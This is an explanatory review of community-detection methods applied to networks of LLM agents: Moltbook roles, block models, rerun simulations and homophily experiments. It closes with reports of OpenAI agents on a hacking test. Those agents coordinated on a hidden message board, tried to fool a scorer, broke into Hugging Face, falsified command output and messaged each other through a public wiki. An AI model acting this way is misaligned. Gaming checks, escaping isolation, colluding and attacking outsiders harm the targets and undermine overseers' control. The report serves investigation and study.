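In a core-periphery structure, agents in the core link densely to one another, while peripheral agents link mainly to the core and seldom to each other. Unequal activity alone is not enough to show this structure. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, looked for it directly among 39,924 Moltbook users. They used k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes agents with fewer than k links until every remaining agent has at least k links to other remaining agents. At k = 102, the highest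 value at which any agents remained, the core had 343 agents, or 0.9% of the network.

They also measured how well the network matched an ideal core-periphery structure. The fit was 0.11, which they call moderate. If this measure is a correlation, as in Borgatti and Everett's original method, 0.11 is weak.

The core is hundreds of times denser than the network as a whole, but hubs would form a dense core even if they chose their partners at random. In a network with roughly 575,000 directed links, the degree-preserving null model predicts 500 × 500/(2 × 575,000) = 0.22 links between two agents that have 500 links each, so a set of such agents would be densely connected by chance. Sodano and colleagues don't report comparing the network with rewired copies, a test that would show whether the core is denser than expected from its members' numbers of links.

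The difference between busy and quiet agents still matters in practice. Removing a random 1% of agents left the largest connected part of the network at 99% of its size, while removing the 1% with the highest out-degree left it at 75%. A platform that wanted to slow the spread of harmful instructions could reasonably start with the busiest agents, which it could find by out-degree without sorting agents into six roles.

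### Criteria that can return one group

Other criteria for choosing the number of groups avoid some of these problems. Most can return a single group, so they are better for checking whether roles or communities exist at all.

| Criterion | What it favors | Can it return one group? | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Tight groups that are far apart | No | A large, tight group dominates the score |
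| Gap statistic | Groups tighter than in data without groups | Yes | Depends on how the comparison data are spread |
| Eigengap | A large jump between consecutive eigenvalues | Yes, if the largest jump follows the first | Ambiguous when groups overlap or links are sparse |
| Informative eigenvalues | One group for each eigenvalue that stands out from noise | Yes | Misses weak groups and can count small cliques |
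| Penalized likelihood | A good fit with few parameters | Yes | Too many groups if the penalty is light, too few if it is heavy |
| Minimum description length | The shortest description of the network | Yes | Merges small groups |
| Cross-validation | Good predictions of hidden links | Yes | Can return too many groups |
| Test of one group against more | One group unless the data reject it | Yes | Rejects it for trivial reasons in large networks |

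The gap statistic works on the same kind of data as the silhouette. The total squared distance between agents and the centers of their groups always falls as k rises, and the gap statistic measures how much faster it falls than it would for agents spread evenly over the same range. In the population of 1,023 agents, the best split in two reduces the total to 32% of its original value, compared with 25% for evenly spread agents, so the gap statistic correctly returns one group.

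It does worse on the 100 agents, where it returns four groups: the 94 inactive agents and three pairs. The 94 are identical and add nothing to the squared distances, so the method in effect compares six active agents with 100 evenly spread ones. A better comparison would keep the large share of inactive agents and spread out only the rest.

The eigengap and the count of informative eigenvalues both come from spectral clustering. In the earlier example of four agents with nearly uniform mutual information, the eigenvalues were 0, 1.29, 1.35 and 1.35. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one group, although splitting by sign always returned two.

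We can estimate the number of groups by counting the eigenvalues above a calculated limit on what noise can produce, rather than looking for a jump. For sparse networks, the count should use the non-backtracking matrix, because hubs create misleading eigenvalues in the ordinary matrices. If groups differ in size or strength, some may produce eigenvalues above the limit while others don't, so the count is best treated as a minimum for the number of large groups.

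Likelihood methods fit a stochastic block model (SBM) for each number of groups. The best fit never gets worse as the number rises, because a model with more groups can always reproduce one with fewer. An SBM has one link probability within each group and one between each pair of groups, so it has 3 for two groups, 21 for six and 210 for 20. A penalty corrects for these extra parameters. It also needs to correct for assigning agents to groups because, as with modularity, the best of so many possible divisions can fit well by luck.

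Minimum description length selects the grouping that gives the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct the network exactly. The message describes both the groups and the network given those groups, and its length is measured in bits. Groups are worth including only if they save more bits in describing the network than it takes to describe the groups themselves.

Take the six agents from the first section, who form two triangles joined by one link, and suppose that the receiver knows there are six agents and seven links. Without groups, the message must pick out one of 6,435 possible networks, which takes log₂ 6,435 = 12.65 bits. With two groups, the message has three parts:

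1. Which of the 31 possible splits to use: 4.95 bits.
2. How many links lie inside each group: 4.00 bits.
3. Which of the nine pairs across the groups has the remaining link: 3.17 bits.

Every pair inside the triangles has a link, so the triangles need no further description, and the total is 12.12 bits. Saving half a bit is close to a tie, and a slightly different code would favor a single group. This agrees with the first section, where the two triangles were not statistically significant when compared with random networks. For two cliques of ten joined by one link, the same calculation gives 186 bits without groups and 37 with them.

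Peixoto developed the best-known version of this method for block models. The description of the links between groups gets longer with the square of the number of groups, so the method can't find many small groups. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and Clauset, 2018) describes an argument that the maximum number of groups it can find grows like the square root of the number of links. The Moltbook comment network of Price and colleagues has 108,512 links, which gives a square root of 329 and would mean an average of about 43 agents per group. The true limit could be a few times higher or lower, but the method still couldn't pick out the teams in a population made up of teams of five. A nested version, which also groups the groups, can find smaller groups.

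Cross-validation hides some links, fits the model to the rest and keeps the number of groups that best predicts the hidden ones. It needs no explicit penalty, because groups that fit only noise should predict badly. But Ghasemian and colleagues cite work showing that it can still choose too many groups. When a forum thread produces five links among the same agents, four of them make the fifth easy to predict. Hiding whole threads instead of single links would be a fairer test.

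To test whether a network has more than one group, we can start from a model without groups and look for evidence against it, for example by comparing the network's modularity with that of rewired copies. Some tests then compare two groups with three, and so on, until the smaller number is no longer rejected. On a network as large as Moltbook's, however, such a test can reject one group because of trivial departures from the model and then keep adding groups far beyond any useful number.

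### Hubs against camps

Counting groups correctly doesn't help if the model divides agents by the wrong property. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, showed how an ordinary SBM can group nodes by activity instead of by community. An ordinary SBM assumes that all members of a group have about the same number of links. If some have 45 and others 5, separating the busy agents from the quiet ones can often improve the model's fit.

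A degree-corrected SBM gives each agent its own activity level. The expected number of links between agents i and j becomes

θᵢ θⱼ ω

where θᵢ and θⱼ reflect how active the two agents are and ω depends only on their groups. For a fixed number of groups, fitting either model means finding the partition with the highest value of

Σ pᵣₛ log₂[pᵣₛ/(xᵣxₛ)], summed over all ordered pairs of groups r, s

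Here pᵣₛ is the probability that a randomly chosen link, followed in a random direction, runs from group r to group s. In the ordinary model, xᵣ is the share of agents in group r, and in the degree-corrected model it is the share of link ends. The score measures how much the links between groups differ from what we would expect given only the groups' sizes, in the ordinary model, or only their activity, in the degree-corrected model.

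Suppose 2,000 agents form two camps of 1,000. In each camp, 100 hubs have 45 links each and the other 900 agents have 5. 80% of links stay inside a camp, but otherwise the chance that two agents are linked depends only on how active they are.

| Division into two groups | Ordinary SBM | Degree-corrected SBM |
|---|---|---|
| The two camps | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Hubs and everyone else | 1.47 | 0 |

The ordinary model fits much better when the hubs are in a separate group. Hubs are 10% of agents but have half of all link ends, so 25% of links run between two hubs. A model that ignores differences in activity predicts 1%. The degree-corrected model already predicts 25%, so separating the hubs doesn't improve its fit, and dividing the agents by camp works better.

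Karrer and Newman tested both models on two networks from earlier sections, the karate club and the 1,222 political blogs. In the karate club, the ordinary SBM separated members with many friends from members with few, while the degree-corrected SBM recovered the two factions except for one member on the boundary.

In the blog network, where each blog is labeled as liberal or conservative, the ordinary SBM again separated hubs from the rest. Its groups had a normalized mutual information of 0.0001 with the political labels, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.72 for the degree-corrected SBM. A better search would not have led the ordinary model to the political division, because that division had a lower score in the model than the division by activity.

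*Mixture Models and Networks*, a 2020 overview, notes that when degrees are highly skewed, an ordinary stochastic block model often finds only a core and a periphery, with nodes grouped mostly by degree. Karrer and Newman expected the same with more groups, so that a model with three would tend to separate high, medium and low degrees. The six Moltbook roles follow a similar order, from periphery to active contributors to hubs. They came from k-means, which is a different method but also had no way to discount activity.

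An analyst could also correct for activity here by rewiring the reply network many times, keeping each agent's degrees fixed, and comparing each agent's betweenness with its average in the rewired copies. An agent that connects distant parts of Moltbook far more often than others with the same number of replies would be a connector in a more meaningful sense. If few such agents exist, the roles add little to a list of agents sorted by activity.

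Degree correction is not always the right choice. It can hide the division between a club's leaders and its other members, which may be what someone wants to find. It also adds a parameter for every agent, which a small network may not justify. *Model Selection for Degree-corrected Block Models* (2012) tested whether the data support the correction and found decisive support for the blogs but less clear evidence for the karate club.

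Karrer and Newman set the number of groups to two in both networks and say that having to supply this number is perhaps the main drawback of their model. If the number is left open, modularity in the karate club is highest for four groups, at about 0.42, compared with about 0.37 for the best split in two. The four groups roughly divide each faction in half. One consists of five members whose only connection to the rest of the club is through the instructor, so it is hard to call that group a mistake.

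*A Review of Stochastic Block Models and Extensions for Graph Clustering* (2019) reports that a nested SBM found 20 groups within the two political camps of the blog network. Peel and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked these subgroups partly because the two camps fit a simple story. Both counts can be correct, since the smaller groups are parts of the larger ones. Two groups are enough to predict how a blogger will vote, but someone studying how a rumor spreads among conservative blogs would need the finer division.

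### Sixteen algorithms on 572 networks

Ghasemian and colleagues found similar disagreement when they ran 16 algorithms on 572 real networks, of which 34% were biological, 22% social and 21% economic. Given the same network, some algorithms found ten times as many groups as others. Overall, the number of groups rose roughly with the square root of the network's size, as theory predicts for sparse networks, but the algorithms differed widely around that trend.

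To see which algorithms found too many groups or too few, the researchers removed some of each network's links before looking for communities. They then measured how well the communities predicted the remaining links and the missing ones. An algorithm that predicts the remaining links well but the missing ones badly has fitted noise, while one that predicts both badly has missed real structure.

No algorithm was best on every network. SBMs with a penalty or a Bayesian prior tended to do best, and minimum description length was the best general choice. It is therefore a sensible starting point for a network of agents, but none of the 572 networks included LLM agents, and the study ignored the weights and directions of links. A method that predicts missing links well may also be poor at finding a coalition, because the coalition's members could account for only a few of those links.

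Peel and colleagues proved that every community detection algorithm has the same average accuracy across all possible problems, where a problem is a network together with the groups that supposedly produced it. This no-free-lunch theorem appears to rule out a best method.

The theorem's average includes many problems nobody would want to solve. For example, three agents can form eight different networks, and there are five ways to divide them into groups. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible relationship between networks and groups, so on average each network goes with all five divisions equally often. Under that weighting, the links carry no information about the groups, so no algorithm could do better than one that ignores the links.

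The theorem also depends on how one measures accuracy. With normalized mutual information, an algorithm that always puts each of the three agents in its own group scores 0.66 on average, while one that always puts them together scores 0.20, although both ignore the links. Peel and colleagues therefore used adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This measure still gives the two extreme answers a slight advantage, though it shrinks extremely quickly as networks grow. *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection* (2019) gives a version of the theorem without this advantage.

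The theorem still allows some methods to be consistently better than others on real forums, which are a tiny, unusual part of all possible problems. Peel and colleagues make this point, and the differences that Ghasemian and colleagues measured are consistent with it. The theorem also does not justify using a bad criterion, because a silhouette of 0.917 for an absurd grouping is misleading whichever algorithm produced the groups.

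The theorem does rule out claiming that a method is best for every network because it won on some benchmark. For example, an analyst who expects groups of agents that avoid replying to each other should not choose a method designed for dense communities just because it worked well on friendship networks.

### Labels and ground truth

Researchers often choose between methods by checking which one recovers known labels, such as the factions in the karate club. Such labels are the ground truth only in artificial networks, where the experimenter planted the groups. In a real network, they are one of many facts about the nodes. If Zachary had recorded the club's four officers but not its factions, the ordinary SBM would have matched the label better, and researchers might have concluded from the same network that degree correction was harmful.

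Labels can also be wrong. Another popular test case links American college football teams that played each other in one season, but its labels record the teams' conferences from a different season.

Peel and colleagues propose using labels in another way, with a test of whether a label is related to the network at all:

1. Divide the agents by the label, for example the language model that each one runs on.
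2. Fit an SBM to this division and calculate how many bits it takes to describe the network.
3. Shuffle the labels among the agents, leaving the links alone, and calculate the number of bits again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that describe the network at least as briefly as the real labels do.

They applied the test to 71 lawyers at one firm, with separate networks for friendship, shared cases and advice. Office location and seniority were both strongly related to all three networks, while law school was not clearly related to any. Since two different labels explain the same links, neither can be the single correct grouping for an algorithm to recover.

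The result can also depend on whether the model corrects for degree. In the advice network, gender had a p-value of 0.010 with the ordinary SBM but 0.205 with the degree-corrected one. This suggests that gender may have been related more to how much advice lawyers gave or received than to which lawyers they exchanged it with.

The test can give a small p-value even when the relationship is weak. It can detect a relevant label even when the groups are too weak for any algorithm to recover from the links. This makes it useful for questions such as whether agents on the same model interact differently with each other, but it can't show that the model determines most of what they do.

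Moltbook's public data don't include which model each agent runs on, so this test is not yet possible there. Yee and Sharma acknowledge that agents on more capable models may occupy the central positions, in which case the roles would partly reflect differences that existed before the agents met. The site's operators or the agents' owners could supply the missing model labels. Forum membership is already public, but a match between it and the roles would be unsurprising, since agents can reply only to posts in forums they visit.

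### Roles without division of labor

The word "role" also suggests that agents divide up work. Yee and Sharma looked for cooperation separately, in technical threads that lasted at least 30 minutes and had at least three agents and five comments. Of 60,045 technical threads, 164 qualified. Yee and Sharma scored each thread on whether it contained code, tests and valid syntax, and on the length and technical vocabulary of its comments.

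Only 11 of the 164 threads scored at least 0.5 out of 1. On average, the 164 threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads with fewer than three participants. Yee and Sharma caution that long discussions may involve harder problems. The score is also based on the appearance of a technical answer, not on whether the answer solved anything. The result is therefore weak evidence that cooperation made agents less effective, but it doesn't show a productive division of labor either.

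A more direct test would connect the two parts of the study by comparing threads of the same size. If the roles are complementary, threads that combine connectors with active contributors should do better than threads with only one kind of agent. The comparison has to hold size constant because successful threads had 21 participants on average, compared with 9.4 in the others, and larger threads are more likely to include several roles by chance. It should also assign roles using only activity from before each thread began. Otherwise, an agent could be classified as a connector because it took part in a large, successful discussion, and its role would then seem to explain that success.

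## Fifty agents in ten repeated worlds: which structure comes back

Researchers can resample Moltbook's agents or repeat an algorithm on its replies, but they can't restart the site to see whether the same agents would end up with the same partners. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) used a simulation instead, running a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Some pairs of agents stayed in contact in more of the worlds than chance would explain, but the effect is small and has appeared with only one combination of model and personas.

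### Contact and sustained pairs

Each agent had a written persona and a memory it wrote itself, but no task. It could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. It woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. All ten worlds had the same personas, platforms and model, Qwen3.5-122B. They differed only because the model's output is partly random, which also changed when the agents took their turns.

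Two agents are in contact in a given hour if one messages or mentions the other, or reads something the other wrote. The contact network links every pair that was in contact at least once in the first 56 hours. Because reading counts as contact, some links connect an author to a reader, as on Moltbook.

A sustained pair is one that stays in contact for at least seven straight hours. Alisch and colleagues chose seven because the chance that a pair would continue rose with each hour of contact and leveled off near 90% at the seventh. In any given hour, 57% of the pairs that had been in contact for less than seven hours fell silent, and only 4% became sustained. An average world had 81 sustained pairs, or 6.6% of the 1,225 possible pairs.

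### Which pairs came back

The same 50 personas appear in every world, so Alisch and colleagues could count how many worlds each pair was sustained in. They compared these counts with two chance baselines. The simpler one gives every pair the same 6.6% chance of being sustained in each world. The other, a degree-preserving null, randomly swaps partners among the sustained pairs within each world.

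The second baseline is necessary because sociable agents are more likely to pair up by chance. Two agents with six sustained partners each in every world would do so in about two of the ten worlds, compared with 0.7 for an average pair.

| Sustained in at least | Observed pairs | Expected with equal chances | Expected with degrees preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 world | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
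| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 worlds | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Almost twice as many pairs recur in three or more worlds as would if every pair were equally likely to form, but differences in sociability account for nearly all of the excess. The number of pairs that recur in four or more worlds is 1.9 times what the degree-preserving null predicts, and none of the 400 rewired versions had as many as 23. For five or more worlds, the ratio is 2.7, though it is based on six pairs. The excess at four or more worlds remains when a sustained pair is defined as having at least five to ten hours of contact, but disappears when the threshold is four hours.

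The ratios make the effect sound larger than it is. The counts in the table imply that any two of the ten worlds shared, on average, 8.8 of their roughly 81 sustained pairs. The degree-preserving null predicts 7.6, and the figure would be 5.3 if every pair were equally likely. Someone who reran a world should therefore expect about nine in ten of the sustained pairs to be different.

It is also unclear why some pairs recur. Similar personalities did not predict sustained pairs, and similar persona texts predicted them only weakly. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact became sustained at 1.24 times the usual rate. But these emotional signals added almost nothing to predictions that already used how much the two agents had talked during those hours.

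Platform habits are another possible explanation. If two personas lead their agents to the group workspaces, those agents will keep meeting there. The degree-preserving null doesn't account for this, because it can swap an agent's partner in a workspace for one it would meet only on the public feed. Allowing swaps only between pairs that mainly used the same platform would show how much of the excess remains.

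Alisch and colleagues tested more directly whether an agent responds to a particular partner. They took two active agents with different sustained partners and swapped their memories and conversation histories, but not their personas. One of the agents was Leonard, whose sustained partner was Mary. Without the swap, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages over the next day. With the swap, she sent it none and sent 30 to the account that now had Leonard's memory. This is a single case, but it suggests that Mary was responding to what Leonard's account wrote and not merely to its name. The two had no shared task, so their attachment is not evidence of a coalition.

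### Other models and other personas

Alisch and colleagues repeated the analysis with another model, Llama 4 Scout, and with personas from three other collections. None of these four variations showed an excess over its own degree-preserving null.

| Model and personas | Worlds | Pairs sustained in at least three | Expected with degrees preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original personas | 10 | 56 | 53.3 |
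| Llama 4 Scout, original personas | 10 | 11 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5, PersonaHub | 5 | 29 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5, Anthology | 5 | 19 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5, Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 153 | 200 |

The Llama 4 Scout result is informative because it also comes from ten worlds. No pair was sustained in four or more of them, while the null predicted 1.9 such pairs. An excess as large as the original one would have produced about 3.7, with about a 2% chance of finding none.

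Five worlds are probably too few to detect the effect. If a pair has a 30% chance of being sustained in each world, it has a 35% chance of being sustained in at least four of ten worlds, but only a 3% chance in at least four of five. Alisch and colleagues checked this by drawing 60 random sets of five from the original ten worlds. On average, 11.4 pairs were sustained in three or more of the five worlds, compared with 7.3 expected, but the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.17).

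But a lack of data doesn't explain why all four counts fall below their nulls. The counts may be low because busy agents mostly paired with quiet ones. Since there are many quiet agents, each such pair would recur less often than if busy agents also paired with one another, as they do in the rewired worlds. Agents with the Twin-2K-500 personas also had 13 sustained partners each, compared with 3.2 in the original worlds, which makes it harder for particular pairs to stand out. Alisch and colleagues conclude that the recurrence of particular pairs is established only for the original model and personas.

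### A modularity of 0.43 in every world

The contact networks had an average modularity of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the ten worlds. Alisch and colleagues call this value typical of human social networks. They compared the networks' clustering and path lengths with those of random networks but did not compare modularity with any null model.

Estimating the chance score requires the network's density, which the supplement gives only as a plot. A separate analysis in the supplement counts between 473 and 695 pairs per world that made first contact, which would be 39% to 57% of all pairs. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, with its correction for dense networks, gives a score between 0.12 and 0.17 for a random network of this kind.

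Those counts don't fit the paper's other figures. The study reports a small-world coefficient of 2.8. This coefficient is the network's clustering divided by its path length, each measured relative to a random network. Clustering can't exceed 1, and in a random network it roughly equals the density, so a coefficient of 2.8 requires a density below about 36%.

| Share of pairs in contact | Estimated chance modularity |
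|---|---|
| 57% | 0.12 |
| 39% | 0.17 |
| 36% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 9% | 0.44 |

Modularity would reach 0.43 by chance only if about 9% of pairs, or some 110, had ever been in contact. An average world had 81 sustained pairs, and most pairs that made contact never became sustained, so more than 110 pairs were almost certainly in contact at some point. The modularity is therefore probably well above chance. But group workspaces could produce much of the excess, because everyone who reads a workspace is in contact with everyone who writes there, which creates tightly connected groups.

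The small spread across worlds doesn't show whether the modularity scores differ from chance, because the scores of ten random networks of the same size and density would vary just as little. Alisch and colleagues count a measure as stable if its average over the ten worlds is at least 1.4 times its standard deviation, and 32 of 37 measures passed. Modularity would have passed with a standard deviation as high as 0.30. The five that failed were measures whose expected value by chance is near zero, such as regional homophily, the tendency to link with agents from the same region. Purely random networks would also pass on modularity and fail on those measures.

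A stable score also doesn't mean that the communities are the same, since all ten worlds could score 0.43 with entirely different groups. Alisch and colleagues tested whether pairs came back but didn't run that test on communities.

### Repeating the algorithm, the sample or the world

Researchers use "stable" and "reproducible" for the results of quite different tests.

| What the researcher repeats | What changes | What agreement suggests |
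|---|---|---|
| The algorithm, on one network | Random choices in the search | The search reliably finds this answer |
| The sampling, from one log | Which agents or links are included | A few observations did not decide the result |
| The world, from the same start | The agents' choices and their timing | The result comes from the setup, not from one chain of events |

Yee and Sharma's six groups of Moltbook agents remained stable under resampling, but that does not show that a second Moltbook would have had the same groups. Rerunning the world tests this, but it takes far more computing. The ten original worlds took about 700 hours in total on a system with 32 high-end processors. Chance can produce stable results in all of these tests, so a comparison with chance is still necessary.

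Even repeating the algorithm on one network can give very different groups. The ring of 30 cliques has two equally good ways to merge neighbors, since each clique can join the one on its left or its right. The two partitions have no merged pair in common, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between them is only 0.41.

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) showed that near-ties like this are normal in networks with many groups. If a network has k groups with equal degree sums, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways to merge neighboring groups among those 20, and up to 52 trillion if every group has links to every other. Merging several groups lowers modularity more than merging two, but many of these partitions still score close to the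 best one, so the best partition is harder to identify in networks with more groups.

High-scoring partitions can differ in their large groups as well as their small ones. In a bacterium's metabolic network with 482 nodes, Good and colleagues found that almost half of the disagreement between such partitions concerned the two largest groups. Repeated runs of the Louvain algorithm also understated the variety. The average density of the groups varied less than half as much across Louvain's partitions as across those from a slower, broader search. Ten Louvain runs may therefore agree because they searched the same part of the space of possible partitions.

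Near-ties in modularity are probably a minor problem for a network of 50 agents. With five equal groups, merging two could lower modularity by up to 0.08, which is more than the spread between worlds. Near-ties matter more for the 56 Moltbook communities of Price and colleagues. If those were equal in size, merging two would lower modularity by at most 0.0013, even at their higher resolution setting.

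### Combining many partitions

Consensus clustering tries to turn this disagreement into a single, more reliable answer. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, showed that it can work with any existing algorithm:

1. Run the algorithm many times on the same network.
2. For every pair of nodes, record the share of runs that put them in the same group.
3. Discard shares below a chosen cutoff.
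4. Treat the remaining shares as the weights of a new network, and repeat the steps on it until every run gives the same partition.

Suppose half of the runs on the ring merge each clique with its left neighbor and half with its right. Two nodes in the same clique are grouped together in every run, while nodes in neighboring cliques are grouped together in half of them. With a cutoff above 50%, only the links inside cliques remain, and the method returns the 30 separate cliques that modularity had missed. With no cutoff, the 25 pairs of nodes between two neighboring cliques have a total weight of 12.5, more than the total of 10 inside each clique. Modularity then merges about four cliques at a time, which is worse than any of the original runs.

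A consensus can also hide ambiguity. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) found three very different explanations of the karate club network, including one in which it has no groups. Partitions with more than one group together had about half of the probability. Averaging such explanations could produce a partition that none of them supports. *Representative community divisions of networks* (2021) reports that two or more partitions often summarize a real network better than one does, and *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) notes that some nodes may have no clear consensus group.

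Runs on a random network may also reach a consensus, so *Multiresolution Consensus Clustering in Networks* (2017) adds a permutation-based null model and a significance level to the procedure.

The same approach could show whether communities recurred across the ten worlds. An analyst would find the communities in each world, then record the share of worlds in which each pair of agents was in the same community. Repeating this with rewired contact networks would show how much agreement to expect from sociability alone. If five agents were together in eight of the ten worlds, and no group of five recurred nearly as often in any rewired set, that would be much better evidence of a recurring group than ten similar modularity scores.

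### Partners chosen from a menu

Every rerun of a world also repeats the experimenters' choices, so a result can be highly reproducible because the design produces it. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had LLMs build networks by choosing partners from a list. They told each new agent one fact about itself, such as that it was liberal, and showed it 50 existing members. Each member was listed with a random four-letter name, its number of connections and the same kind of fact about itself. The new agent had to choose three of them. The networks grew to 350 agents.

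The table shows assortativity, which is 1 if all links join agents with the same label and about 0 if the labels make no difference.

| Model | Political label | Age label | Gender label | No label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

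With two equally common labels, an assortativity of 0.96 means 98% of links join agents with the same label. Dividing such a network by political label gives a modularity of 0.48, so a community detection algorithm would very likely find two camps. The result was highly repeatable, with standard errors of about 0.005 or less for the political label.

But the agents saw only meaningless names, numbers of connections and political labels, so they had little basis for choosing except politics or popularity. Hilbert, in *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks*, remarks that the resulting picture looks much like a well-known map of political polarization among people. In the experiment, though, the question the agents were asked may have created the division.

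Llama 4 Scout sorted strongly by politics and hardly at all by gender, so the content of the label mattered and the menu alone doesn't explain the sorting. The condition without labels shows that seeing them caused the sorting, but it doesn't show that agents would seek out the same information in conversation. Showing a meaningless label, such as a team color, would reveal how much sorting the format produces by itself. Showing several attributes at once would test whether politics still dominates.

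Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also did not control for bias toward some of the random names. *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023) had found that GPT-3.5's bias toward some tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, could distort the networks it built. Such a bias could create artificial hubs, but it is unlikely to explain the political camps because the names were unrelated to the labels.

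Papachristou and Yuan (2024) also found strong homophily and high modularity in networks built by LLMs. Alisch and colleagues group that study with those that gave agents a list of candidates. In the freely formed networks, agents showed no preference for others from the same region and only a weak tendency to link with agents who had similar personalities. Alisch and colleagues attribute the difference to the experimental design, which is plausible, but the studies also used mostly different models and attributes, and neither region nor personality is a political label.

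For a direct comparison, researchers could show each of the 50 personas a labeled list of the other 49, ask it to choose three, and check whether those choices matched its sustained partners in the ten worlds. If the choices split by label but the sustained pairs did not, the labeled list would be the likely source of the camps.

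## OpenAI agents on shared message boards: groups known from what agents wrote

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents wrote messages to each other to ask for help, answer and divide up work. Investigators could see this coordination in the messages and did not have to divide a network into groups to find it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what the agents did from July 7 to 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and could redact non-public information from their report.

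The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. On the evening of July 8, an agent with one of these impossible tasks realized it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

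About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this board by July 13. These 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the imagined scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

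The board's messages included 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results, and 3,810 messages that coordinated work, for example by claiming a task or asking others to hold off. A strict search found 24,778 messages that addressed or answered a particular agent, and it probably missed many more. One coordinator, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it, but the sample is small and the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

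The best evidence of coordination comes from messages that changed what an agent was about to do. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In another project, only agent B had permission to write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and B didn't answer, agent D hesitated to break the rule, announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the file. B later thanked D and left the replacement alone.

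Coordination also failed at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied.

### How the investigators found the participants

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript records what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI traced 6, so most of the activity was missing from the set.

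OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained the board's address. The two sets together held about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified the likely writer of 6 more. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true share could also be about 95%, but even then few messages would have come from unknown agents. Because the check sampled messages, it is better evidence about agents that posted often than about those that posted once or only read.

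The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went through the transcripts and marked agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking for exposed passwords. The count depends on that definition and on the model's judgment, which the investigators could check only in part. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

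The investigators had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun events with one thing changed. Agents exchanged some messages elsewhere, and many transcripts have gaps. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded output of some commands, although every case found was a small and obvious test. These problems could hide some participants or distort individual episodes, but they are unlikely to have produced thousands of requests and answers.

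### A second board on a public wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes agents that had been writing on DseWiki, a little-used German programming site. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the timeline. The agents began posting on May 24, made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, and stopped on June 22 except for a short burst on July 1 and 2. They appear to have had web research tasks with a time limit, and they left one another answers.

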